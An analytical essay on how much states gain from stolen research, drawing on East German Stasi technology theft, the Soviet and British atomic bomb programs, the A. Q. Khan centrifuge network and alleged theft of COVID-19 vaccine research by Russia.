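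According to an article on the website OODA Loop, she thought the spying had early successes, including the "reinvention" of polyurethane and a copy of the IBM 360, the leading mainframe computer of the 1960s. By 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. The country ran into trouble in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it tried to make advanced memory chips.

In *Out of Sight* (2008), the historian Jonathan Zatlin describes one of those attempts in detail. In 1985 Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics trader who spied for the Stasi, persuaded the Japanese company Toshiba to break the Western embargo. For 25 million West German marks, Toshiba supplied equipment and know-how for making 256K memory chips, the most advanced of the time. Two years later Toshiba was caught up in a scandal over illegal sales to the Soviet Union, and it offered to return 95% of the money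 if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger made copies of the templates, then smashed the copies and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched. East Germany kept the originals.

East Germany then had great difficulty using them. Chip factories need extremely clean rooms, which East German industry struggled to build, and shortages in the planned economy kept interrupting production. Each 256K chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, at least ten times the price of similar chips in Western Europe, which sold for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks at the official exchange rate. The government sold the chip to domestic manufacturers for 17 marks and covered the difference. When a still more advanced chip was unveiled, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked when mass production would begin, and his embarrassed hosts hurried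 him away. Zatlin puts the total investment in microelectronics at 14 billion West German marks, with little return.

East Germany could make the chip only at an absurdly high cost, even though Toshiba, by Zatlin's account, supplied products, know-how and customer service with remarkable zeal. This case is especially discouraging for a state that relies on hackers, because hacking doesn't bring that kind of help from a supplier.

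The two verdicts differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. Macrakis and Zatlin compare East Germany with the West, and by that measure electronics was a failure. Glitz and Meyersson compare East Germany with what it would have been without its spies. Their 2017 figures for computers and electronics show how both can be right. West German productivity in the industry was 376% above the East German level in 1972 and 416% above it in 1989, but without espionage the gap would have reached 562%. East German productivity therefore fell from 21% of the West German level to 19%, rather than to 15%. In the OODA Loop article, Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up rather than to become a world leader.

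The simulation may overstate how much espionage helped electronics, though. It applies the same average effect to every industry, but the results by initial gap suggest that stolen items did little for the industries furthest behind, and the gap in electronics was more than twice the average.

There is also disagreement about whether the money could have achieved more elsewhere. The last head of the Stasi's foreign branch said that by the late 1980s it spent about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year on operations. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks, which would be a very large return. The Stasi's own estimate was 1.5 billion East German marks a year, which is far less but still many times the cost.

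Those budgets, however, covered only the spying, not the factories, clean rooms and subsidies that East Germany needed to use the results. Productivity statistics capture some of this waste, because TFP falls when an industry installs more machines without producing more. They don't measure what 14 billion marks might have achieved in machine building or chemicals, where East German firms had better prospects. Macrakis could therefore be right that the strategy was a mistake, even if most of the thefts paid for themselves. Zatlin similarly calls the savings on research "beside the point," though he accepts that they were real.

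### Why the victim's loss is a poor guide

Studies of modern espionage mostly measure what the victims lost, because victims are easier to find than beneficiaries. Kao and Tadepalli compared firms that lost secrets with other firms in the same industry and year, and found that the victims' revenue fell by about 40%. Research spending fell by a similar amount, though more gradually. The victims were usually prominent, and in over half of the cases the victim was among the three largest listed firms in its line of business.

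Kao and Tadepalli's most persuasive evidence that theft caused the losses comes from the 38 attempts that failed, such as David Lee's at Valspar. The firms targeted in those attempts suffered no comparable fall in revenue. They acknowledge that firms with poor security may be more likely both to lose secrets and to decline for other reasons, but the two groups of firms looked alike before the attempts. The difference in research spending between the groups is too uncertain to show whether theft affected it.

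Estimates of the effects on trade are less certain. In their December 2025 draft, Kao and Tadepalli estimated that American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports dipped and then recovered, with no net rise. In March 2026 they revised the American figure to 40%. In both drafts they also estimated that world exports in these sectors fell by 10%, so other countries did not replace all the sales that American firms lost.

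These figures don't show that China gained nothing. Chinese exports rose in sectors where espionage had failed, so something other than theft was raising them, and the comparison that works for American firms does not work for China. Kao and Tadepalli wrote in their December draft that the effects they had found for China might be overstated, and in their March draft that the effects were, if anything, understated. Taken literally, the March interpretation means that stealing American secrets reduced Chinese exports, for which there is no obvious reason. It seems more likely that the sectors differed in some way the data do not capture. Export figures also leave out one of the most likely benefits, that Chinese firms could use the stolen technology to replace imports and sell more at home.

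Even with perfect data, the victim's loss and the thief's gain would usually differ. Suppose a firm sells 100 machines at $10,000 each that cost $5,000 to make, for a profit of $500,000. A competitor steals the design, the price falls to $6,000, and each firm sells 50. Each now makes $50,000, so the victim has lost $450,000 and the thief has gained $50,000. The remaining $400,000 goes to customers, who pay less for the same machines. If the victim then cuts its research, as many victims did in Kao and Tadepalli's data, everyone may lose products it would have invented.

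Espionage can also help the thief without measurably hurting the victim. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German espionage raised East German productivity but had no detectable effect on West Germany's, probably because firms in the two countries rarely competed for the same customers. Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons makers don't take many sales from the companies they steal from either. Those companies may lose very little even when the theft is useful, and a large damage claim in an American court would not be evidence that the thief benefited.

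### Nuclear programs that had willing help

For nuclear weapons, political scientists have compared countries instead of industries. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examines what Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with designing a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help in building plants that can produce such material. Kroenig analysed which states acquired nuclear weapons and when, allowing for differences in wealth, industry and the threats they faced. He found that states that had received this help were more likely to acquire the weapons.

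Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance can hinder a program. This could happen if a government buys equipment that its engineers cannot run, or depends on a supplier that later withdraws. Foreign help could also displace domestic research, as it did in East Germany.

Choosing which countries to compare is also difficult. Most states have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, and those that seek sensitive help are unusually likely to want one. A comparison of all states may therefore overstate the effect of assistance by including the effect of determination. Comparing only states that already had weapons programs reduces this problem but leaves few cases. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so classifying one or two of them differently can change the result. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and they may prefer states that seem likely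 to succeed or, in other cases, states too weak to manage alone.

These studies cover willing transfers, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence about theft. Since the effect of willing help is disputed, we can't assume that stolen drawings have a large effect.

### How far the results apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea

East Germany was well placed to use stolen research. It had long-established chemical and engineering industries, and in 1989 The New York Times called it the communist world's high-technology leader. Its engineers shared a language with most of the people whose research was stolen. State firms sent the Stasi lists of what they needed, and the Stasi had an office at the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena to supply it directly. Few states that steal research today have all these advantages, so a gain of 13.3% is probably more than a weaker industrial economy could expect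 from a similar effort.

The study also leaves out the fields in which Russia, Iran and North Korea are most often accused of espionage, because Glitz and Meyersson had no comparable output data for the military, aerospace or health sectors. The effect could be quite different for a missile program that gets the country's best engineers and priority access to its materials. The difference between strong and weak fields probably does carry over. Russia should gain most in areas such as missiles and aircraft, where it is already close to the frontier, and least in advanced chips.

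*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, describes espionage as an important source of technology for states that are under sanctions or behind the technological frontier. In East Germany, stolen know-how had about the same effect in industries open to imports as in those largely cut off from them, although the estimate for the most cut-off industries was the least precise. If theft mainly replaced trade, the effect should have been largest in those industries. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that stolen know-how may work best together with foreign goods, which would offset its greater value where trade is blocked. If so, an Iranian or North Korean laboratory that cannot buy the right machine would have less use for the stolen instructions.

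North Korea's civilian industries are also much further behind than almost any in the German data. Where the gaps in that data were largest, the effect of espionage could have been zero, and no statistical method can show what happens when the gap is larger still. North Korea's weapons programs are less backward, but a similar study of them would need output figures that nobody has.

Hacking changes the amount of stolen material more than its usefulness. The Stasi received about 8,600 technical items a year, and a single successful intrusion can copy more files than that. A larger haul will contain more valuable documents, but if they are as rare as they were among the Stasi's, someone still has to find them. East Germany had a department of specialists to evaluate what arrived, and its informants were often engineers who could judge what was worth taking. A hacker who copies a whole server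 leaves that judgment to people at home, who may not know the field well enough.

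## What archives show about stolen and donated nuclear designs

The Soviet atomic bomb project is the best-documented case of stolen research reaching people who could judge it. The project's most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain, began atomic research there in 1941 and joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb design that the United States tested in July and used on Nagasaki in August.

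Other spies had started earlier. One in London told Moscow in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of research by the historian David Holloway. After the war, a Soviet physicist quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun* found about 10,000 pages of reports in the secret police's safes, most of them American.

### What the Soviet Union still had to build

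For the first few years this material had little effect. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was working through a new batch of about 3,000 pages. That month he wrote to Lavrenti Beria that the state of Soviet uranium research was "completely unsatisfactory." His laboratory had about a hundred people, very little uranium and no special priority. Secrecy made things worse because Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues that the spies existed. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research at seminars as his own ideas, and the physicists then worked them out independently.

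After the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet government committed far more resources to its own bomb. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project, and prisoners did much of the manual labour. Fuchs's fullest report had arrived only two months before Hiroshima, so the progress that followed cannot be attributed to the new resources alone. But the project also needed uranium and reactors, which no report could supply.

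Even with the design and the resources, the Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books gives the main dates. The first experimental reactor started in December 1946, almost exactly four years after its counterpart in Chicago. A larger reactor began producing plutonium in June 1948, and the test took place on August 29, 1949. Before the test, the project had to find uranium, open mines, build factories to process the ore and train people to run them.

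Designing the weapon also took far more work than the project's leaders expected. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people, somebody asked why he needed so many, according to a chapter by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The laboratory eventually needed many times that number. The physicists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

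Some of the repetition was deliberate. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton told Higgins that the team had sketches but not all the calculations behind them. The scientists redid the calculations, partly to make sure the material was not disinformation. When a recipient distrusts its sources, checking the material uses up some of the time gained by having it.

The schedule also limited how much time a stolen weapon design could save, because a project finishes only when its slowest part does. If making plutonium takes four years and designing the weapon takes three, a stolen design that cuts the three years to one saves two years of design work without bringing the test forward. The Soviet production reactor started only fourteen months before the test, so plutonium was probably close to being the slowest part. If so, reports about reactors and which routes to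 plutonium had worked may have brought the test forward more than the sketch of the bomb did.

### How much time the theft saved

People who have studied the Soviet project, or worked on it, mostly estimate that intelligence saved it between six months and three years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. In an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgii Flerov, a physicist on the project, put the saving at one or two years at most. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of about two to three years.

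Khariton also estimated that the theft saved two or three years, and his estimate is especially credible because he had a reason to give a lower one. In the early 1990s, former intelligence officers were claiming much of the credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov set out to refute them in *The Khariton version*. Khariton still told Higgins that the theft "accelerated our whole programme."

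Holloway argues that Soviet physicists could make good use of the intelligence because they were already so advanced. Their research between 1939 and 1941 had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. A Russian intelligence official made the same point in The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB*, saying that Soviet scientists could not have understood the stolen material if they had not already been close. But a country that is close will also soon succeed by itself. Theft may therefore save the most time for a country that can understand the files but is still many years from the same results.

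The second Soviet bomb offers a rough check on Holloway's dates of 1951 or 1952 for an independent bomb. Khariton's team had been working on its own design before it switched to the American one, and in 1951 it tested a bomb based on Soviet ideas that was much smaller than the copy and twice as powerful. The timing fits Holloway's dates, but building the copy also affected it. The team learned a great deal from that work, which would have brought the 1951 test forward, but spent years on it that could have gone to its own design, which would have delayed the test.

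A book review published by the CIA makes a stronger claim, calling the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. Spying may explain the date of the test, but it is hard to argue that the bomb itself was a direct result of spying. In 1946, American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviets would also have learned a lot without spies, because Hiroshima proved that atomic bombs worked and the American government published a history of the project, the Smyth Report, in 1945.

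The stolen design was also valuable because the Americans had already tested it, so it could have helped Soviet scientists a great deal even if it saved them no time. The physicist Peter Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that copying the Americans was slow and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own way. Khariton supported copying because the American bomb was known to work. Failure would have endangered the scientists as well as the country, since Stalin and Beria had a list of project leaders to arrest if the tests failed.

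### Britain had Fuchs himself

Britain is a useful comparison because it had the Soviet Union's source, Fuchs, on its own team. More than twenty members of that team had worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles. The Americans ended the partnership in 1946 and kept the written records, so the British compiled a manual from memory. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs was particularly helpful because spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of the work at Los Alamos.

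The British also set out to copy the American bomb, which took them five years. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they often didn't know how to make the parts. The British also changed the design, at first for safety reasons, and in the final year they rushed to meet the deadline for the October 1952 test.

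MacKenzie and Spinardi list approximate dates for the early programs, which allow a comparison of how long each took:

| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen design, no Los Alamos veterans |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Design from memory, Los Alamos veterans |
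| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, no known attempt to copy |

Britain had experienced people but took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which suggests that experience wasn't the scarcest ingredient. France took no longer than Britain, even though it apparently developed its own design. Money and priority probably explain much of this, since Britain spent less on producing plutonium and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. The starting dates are also debatable, because Soviet research had resumed by 1943 and France had nuclear research under way before it decided to build weapons. The table therefore can't show how much a design or experienced staff helps, but it does show that neither guarantees a quick result.

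China received a different mixture, with a great deal of willing help for its industry and very little for the weapon. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but broke its promise to deliver a prototype bomb. Chinese colleagues remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak." When the Soviet experts left in 1960, two designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could read. China's difficulties were still mostly practical engineering problems.

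### Livermore's two failures

In 1952 the American government set up the Livermore laboratory in California as a rival to Los Alamos, with full access to the older laboratory's written knowledge, which was more than any spy could hope to get. Livermore's first two tests, on March 31 and April 11, 1953, failed, and the first left the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

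Dennis uses these failures to show how hard it is for competent people to build a weapon from documents alone. But Livermore's designers wanted something completely different from a Los Alamos bomb and used novel materials and techniques, so the documents covered only part of their problem. By contrast, the foreign programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied all seem to have succeeded in their first tests. Caution may explain the difference, since a state testing its first bomb has good reason to choose a design it expects to work. The Livermore failures therefore support the claim that documents do not make people good at inventing more than the claim that people cannot copy from them.

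### The hydrogen bomb and a misleading theft

Fuchs also passed on research about the hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by joining atomic nuclei as well as by splitting them. In April 1946 he attended a secret Los Alamos conference on the "Super," the favoured design at the time, and he left the laboratory two months later. President Truman decided to pursue the Super in January 1950, but within months new calculations showed that the design was unlikely ever to work.

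For *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained a partly declassified history of the American thermonuclear program, written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong," and that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure." American scientists found the successful approach in 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. Bethe described the discovery as the result of a series of accidents.

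The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished the article in December 2025, but its research dates from the 1980s, before much of the Soviet evidence became available. That evidence partly supports Bethe. Khariton told Higgins that the stolen information on the hydrogen bomb was "all wrong." One Soviet group, under Yakov Zel'dovich, worked on a design similar to the Super, and Soviet physicists did not finally abandon that approach until about 1954.

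The Soviet Union succeeded despite this mistake. Kurchatov had asked a second group, under Igor Tamm, to check Zel'dovich's calculations, and it concluded that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different one, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The stolen idea had taken up the time of excellent physicists, but checking it also brought Sakharov into the project. A country with only one competent group might have pursued the unworkable design for much longer. The Americans had made the same mistake on their own, so stolen research can contain the original researchers' errors as well as their results.

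It is less clear how the Soviet Union arrived at its more powerful hydrogen bomb of November 1955, which had features in common with the American design. Hirsch and Mathews suggested Soviet scientists learned the key idea from the fallout of the first American test, in November 1952. Bethe thought the three-year gap was about the time this would take, but admitted, "I can't prove it." He also said British scientists had learned the idea by analysing Soviet fallout that the Americans gave them.

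The journal that translated the article called it controversial and later published a reply by Russian physicists, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected snow in the hope of finding traces of an American test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. A memo reproduced in Physics Today is also some evidence against the fallout theory. A month after the 1952 test, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had tested something of the same type as Sakharov's device. He was wrong, which suggests that Soviet leaders did not yet understand the American design.

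Another theory is that a different spy supplied the idea. The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, became interested in this theory after meeting Russian scientists in 1997, one of whom had suggested that espionage unrelated to Fuchs played a part. Such recollections are much weaker evidence than the documents on the first atomic bomb, and the independent Soviet discovery that Khariton described is at least as plausible.

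### The customers of A. Q. Khan

Far fewer archives are open on later nuclear programs, so their histories depend largely on inspectors' reports, officials' statements and the press. Several of these programs used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the type of uranium needed for weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch company that supplied URENCO, a European enrichment consortium. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names home to Pakistan, and a network around him later sold the technology to three other countries.

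| Recipient | How it got the technology | What arrived | People and parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Theft, by 1975 | Designs and supplier lists | Khan himself, and parts from European firms | Weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, bomb tests in 1998 |
| Iran | Purchases from 1987 | Drawings and sample parts, later parts for about 500 centrifuges | Parts and some advice | Announced its first reactor-grade uranium in 2006 |
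| Libya | Purchases from 1997 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for many more, and papers on a weapon design | Parts and some training | Gave up the program in 2003 without enriching uranium |
| North Korea | Transfers, probably around the late 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges | Coaching by Pakistani experts | Showed American visitors a plant in 2010 that it said had 2,000 centrifuges |

Of the four states that acquired enrichment technology from abroad, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea, only Pakistan stole it. The thief was an insider with three years of experience who went on to run Pakistan's enrichment program. The other three bought the technology from willing sellers.

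How much a state received does not predict what it built. Libya bought one of the most complete packages and produced nothing. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the system Khan promised, and compares it to the sophisticated Western weapons that Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, bought though nobody in his forces could operate them. North Korea apparently received only sample machines and some coaching, yet it eventually built a large plant. By then it had decades of experience with its own reactors and had tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. The evidence on North Korea is uncertain, because the number of machines it received comes from the memoir of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, and visitors who saw the plant in 2010 could not check how well it worked.

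Libya's failure may also look worse than it was. Libya gave up six years after its first delivery, partly because of sanctions and diplomacy, and after Western governments had intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts. Iran had not enriched uranium six years after its first purchase either. It took about nineteen years, including a period when it suspended much of the work during negotiations with European governments. Libya might have succeeded if it had kept going.

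Iran's experience shows how a small gap in practical knowledge can cause delay. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how centrifuges kept destroying themselves until Iranian engineers traced the problem to a simple mistake in how technicians assembled them. An experienced supplier could have warned them, but they found the cause by trial and error and probably lost only some weeks as well as the machines. The losses from many such mistakes add up, but each mistake can be overcome.

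Pakistan also seems to have received a bomb design. According to American officials, China gave it detailed plans for a weapon that had worked in a 1966 test. China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, according to press reports cited by Dennis. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. An American official quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the plans to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will succeed. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's program, but nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without it. A proven design also reduced Pakistan's need for a test, which would have exposed the program.

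### Does missing skill stop a program or only slow it?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, who insisted that even the best computer models could not replace judgment gained through years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped this work for about two generations, the skill would die out and a later state would have to reinvent the weapon, even if it had all the documents.

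Dennis takes the milder view that the absence of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper." The two positions can be reconciled, since a state needs practical skill to build a bomb but can develop that skill through trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that Soviet and British engineers did so. The important disagreement is about how long this takes, and the successful first tests abroad suggest that a few years is usually enough.

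The sociologists also move closer to Dennis by conceding that engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and that later programs know roughly how hard the task is. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that a state willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had done so to some extent.

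Carrigan found that countries that succeed in building nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for important parts of the work. They gain such skills by sending their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian programs, and bringing them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Iran may also have hired help directly. Dennis concluded from a 2011 International Atomic Energy Agency report that Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, had taught Iranians specialized skills. Danilenko has denied working on nuclear weapons.

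R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, offers the strongest evidence that states often don't need outside expertise. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 centrifuge programs from around the world and concluded that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources." LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. By either count, about two-thirds managed largely alone. Kemp explains that the basic technology has stayed the same since the 1960s, while most countries' engineering ability has grown.

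These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that skill has to come from an earlier program. They fit Dennis better, since the engineers could learn as they went. But unaided countries did have published work to draw on. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, published a detailed report in the United States in 1960, and Carrigan notes that it later helped Iraqi scientists. Zippe brought the skill out of the Soviet Union in person, but many other engineers then learned from his report. A working centrifuge is also far short of a large enrichment plant, let alone a bomb. Iraq bought a good deal of equipment but had still not solved enrichment or weapon design when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

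Kemp's evidence implies that stolen files lose value as a technology ages. A country that can build an old centrifuge from public sources saves little by stealing the drawings. It may even lose time if it buys a design that is hard for its factories to make, a danger that also comes up in the political scientists' dispute over whether nuclear assistance helps. Iran's nineteen years look especially long compared with the unaided programs Kemp studied, although Iran was trying to hide its work and politics may have caused much of the delay.

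In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the purpose was to find out whether a small country's physicists could produce a "credible weapon design." After about three years, they had a design that Livermore's experts expected to work.

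The experiment did not require them to produce nuclear material, manufacture parts or test anything, the stages that had caused the Soviet and British engineers most trouble. If three newcomers could design a weapon in about three years, a stolen design would save a country with good physicists at most that much design work, and perhaps no time at all if its nuclear material took longer to produce. A stolen design could save more time in 1945, when far less was public. A tested design can also let a government commit its scarce plutonium or uranium with less fear of failure.

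## COVID-19 vaccines in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Stolen vaccine research had to help quickly to be of much use during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas a nuclear program can usually recover from a mistake that sets it back a year. The results of vaccine programs are also better documented than those of weapons programs, because governments announced vaccine approvals and counted the doses they gave. Officials and security researchers linked hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea to attempts to steal COVID-19 research in 2020 and 2021. Much less is publicly known about what the hackers obtained than about the vaccines the three countries made.

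### Did Russia copy AstraZeneca's vaccine?

In July 2020 Britain's NCSC, backed by Canadian and American agencies, warned that theft was "highly likely" to be the aim of the Russian hacking group APT29. The agencies described the group's malware so that other organizations could look for it, but did not identify any research the group had taken. That November Microsoft revealed that Russian and North Korean hackers had targeted seven drug companies and vaccine researchers in five countries, according to DW's *N. Korea attempts to hack coronavirus firms* (2020).

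In October 2021 the British tabloid The Sun reported, citing anonymous sources, that a foreign agent had stolen the "blueprint" for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in person, and that Russia had copied it to make its own vaccine, Sputnik V. The Kremlin and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, the state fund that markets Sputnik V, denied the story. AstraZeneca and the British government would not comment (Meyer, *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca 'blueprint' to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021).

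The designs of Sputnik V and AstraZeneca's vaccine are strong evidence against copying. Both use an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds, to carry the gene for the COVID-19 virus's spike protein into a person's cells. The adenovirus is altered so that it cannot multiply. The cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a chimpanzee adenovirus for both doses. Sputnik V uses two human adenoviruses, Ad26 in the first dose and Ad5 in the second, because immunity to the first virus could make a second dose of the same one less effective. A copy of AstraZeneca's vaccine would have contained the chimpanzee virus. In its choice of viruses, Sputnik V is closer to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses Ad26, and to the Chinese company CanSino's, which uses Ad5.

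Sputnik V's developer, the Gamaleya Center in Moscow, also had relevant experience. It had worked with human adenoviruses on vaccines against Ebola in 2017 and MERS in 2019. The MERS virus is related to the one that causes COVID-19. This account comes from the Russian fund's rebuttal in Interfax's *RDIF dismisses UK tabloid's allegations of using AstraZeneca's formula* (2021), and the fund had an obvious interest in giving it. But Stronski (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Russia's Sputnik V Vaccine Rollout?*, criticizes almost everything about how Russia promoted and delivered Sputnik V, and still credits Russian scientists with pioneering research on Ebola and MERS vaccines.

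The timeline also makes copying unlikely. Stronski writes that Gamaleya's researchers were injecting a prototype into mice, and then into one another, in the spring of 2020. Any theft that shaped the design must therefore have happened in the first few months of the year, when Oxford's vaccine had at most just entered human trials. Russia also could not have copied a design already known to work, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, because no COVID-19 vaccine had results from a large trial until November 2020, three months after Russia launched Sputnik V.

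The Daily Express, another British newspaper, repeated The Sun's story and published a correction the next day. Russian state media reported the correction as an admission that the theft never happened. According to The Insider's *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints*, the Express withdrew only the claim that Russia had used stolen material to make Sputnik V, and still reported that a spy had taken the blueprints. The Insider also noted that the Russian fund's rebuttal covered only the adenoviruses, so stolen data might still have helped Gamaleya adapt them to the new disease.

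That is possible, but nobody has published evidence for it, and the adaptation was probably one of the easier steps. Gamaleya had recently worked on a vaccine against another coronavirus, and Chinese scientists had published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Notes on production would have been more useful to Russia, since both vaccines require growing large amounts of adenovirus in cell cultures. Even if Russia had AstraZeneca's notes, it still had serious production problems.

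### Sputnik V's second dose

Cells that grow well in a small laboratory vessel may do badly in a large one. In November 2020 a person familiar with Sputnik V's production told The Bell, a Russian business website, that attempts to start larger bioreactors were "generally unsuccessful" and that batches often failed to meet Gamaleya's standards. Manufacturers expected to have hundreds of thousands of doses by the end of the year, although officials had promised tens of millions. A biotechnology investor said that setting up production on this scale usually takes a year and that Russia was trying to do it in weeks. The Moscow Times' *Russia Not on Track for Mass Coronavirus Vaccination by Year-End* (2020), which carried these remarks, also quoted the Russian fund's reply that the bioreactor launches were going well.

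By December the main problem was the second dose. Meduza's *That booster shot is a doozy* reported that, according to an executive at one manufacturer, companies had stockpiled several million first doses, but nobody would say how few second doses there were. Other sources put the number of complete two-dose sets at about 500,000. The second component was "more finicky." Dmitry Morozov, the head of the manufacturer Biocad, explained in The Wire Science that "you actually have to make two different drugs." A country can fully vaccinate only as many people as it has doses of the scarcer component.

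Russia responded partly by changing how it used the vaccine. Trial volunteers had received their second injection after 21 days, but health officials now allowed a gap of up to 50 days. In May 2021 the fund introduced Sputnik Light, which is the first dose on its own. Its claimed efficacy was 79.4%, compared with claims of 91% to 97% for the full course. Morozov later said that manufacturers had resolved the technical questions and that output had reached tens of millions of doses.

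India's experience is more informative about copying because the vaccine's owner wanted companies there to reproduce it. In April 2021 the head of the Russian fund said India could begin making about 50 million doses a month that summer, according to Fortune (2021). Five Indian companies had contracts for 850 million doses by the end of the year, Down To Earth reported. The fund encouraged its Indian partners to share a single technical dossier and to work together on yields and contamination, which Health Policy Watch described as rare in an industry that guards its trade secrets.

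Even so, the second dose delayed the Indian companies. At first India depended on imports from Russia. The Wire Science's *Sputnik V Second Dose Shortage To Delay India's Full Rollout* reports that Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, the Indian distributor, had received about 3 million first doses by June 2021 but only about 360,000 second doses by early July. The company postponed the full launch until it had equal numbers of both. Indian manufacturers also had trouble making the second dose. India Today's *Sputnik V hits production roadblock for second dose of Covid vaccine* cites government sources who said a team of Russian scientists had spent over a month in India trying to solve the manufacturers' problems with the Ad5 component.

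The Russian fund called reports of production delays incorrect and said that its Indian partners had already produced batches that Russia was checking, according to Oneindia's *Reports claiming delay in Sputnik V production not true*. But ANI's *Delay in delivery of Sputnik V to be fully resolved in August* (2021) reports that four days later the Sputnik V team acknowledged delays in delivering the second component, blamed them on the rapid expansion of production, and promised to end them within the month. The two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the delays were.

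India's delay was temporary, and by November 2021 Stronski counted the country among the more successful foreign producers, along with Serbia and South Korea, while factories in Argentina and Brazil had waited a long time to start. India's manufacturers lost months even though they were experienced, had the technical documents, could compare notes with one another and received visits from Russian scientists. A state that stole the same documents and had none of this help would probably have lost more time.

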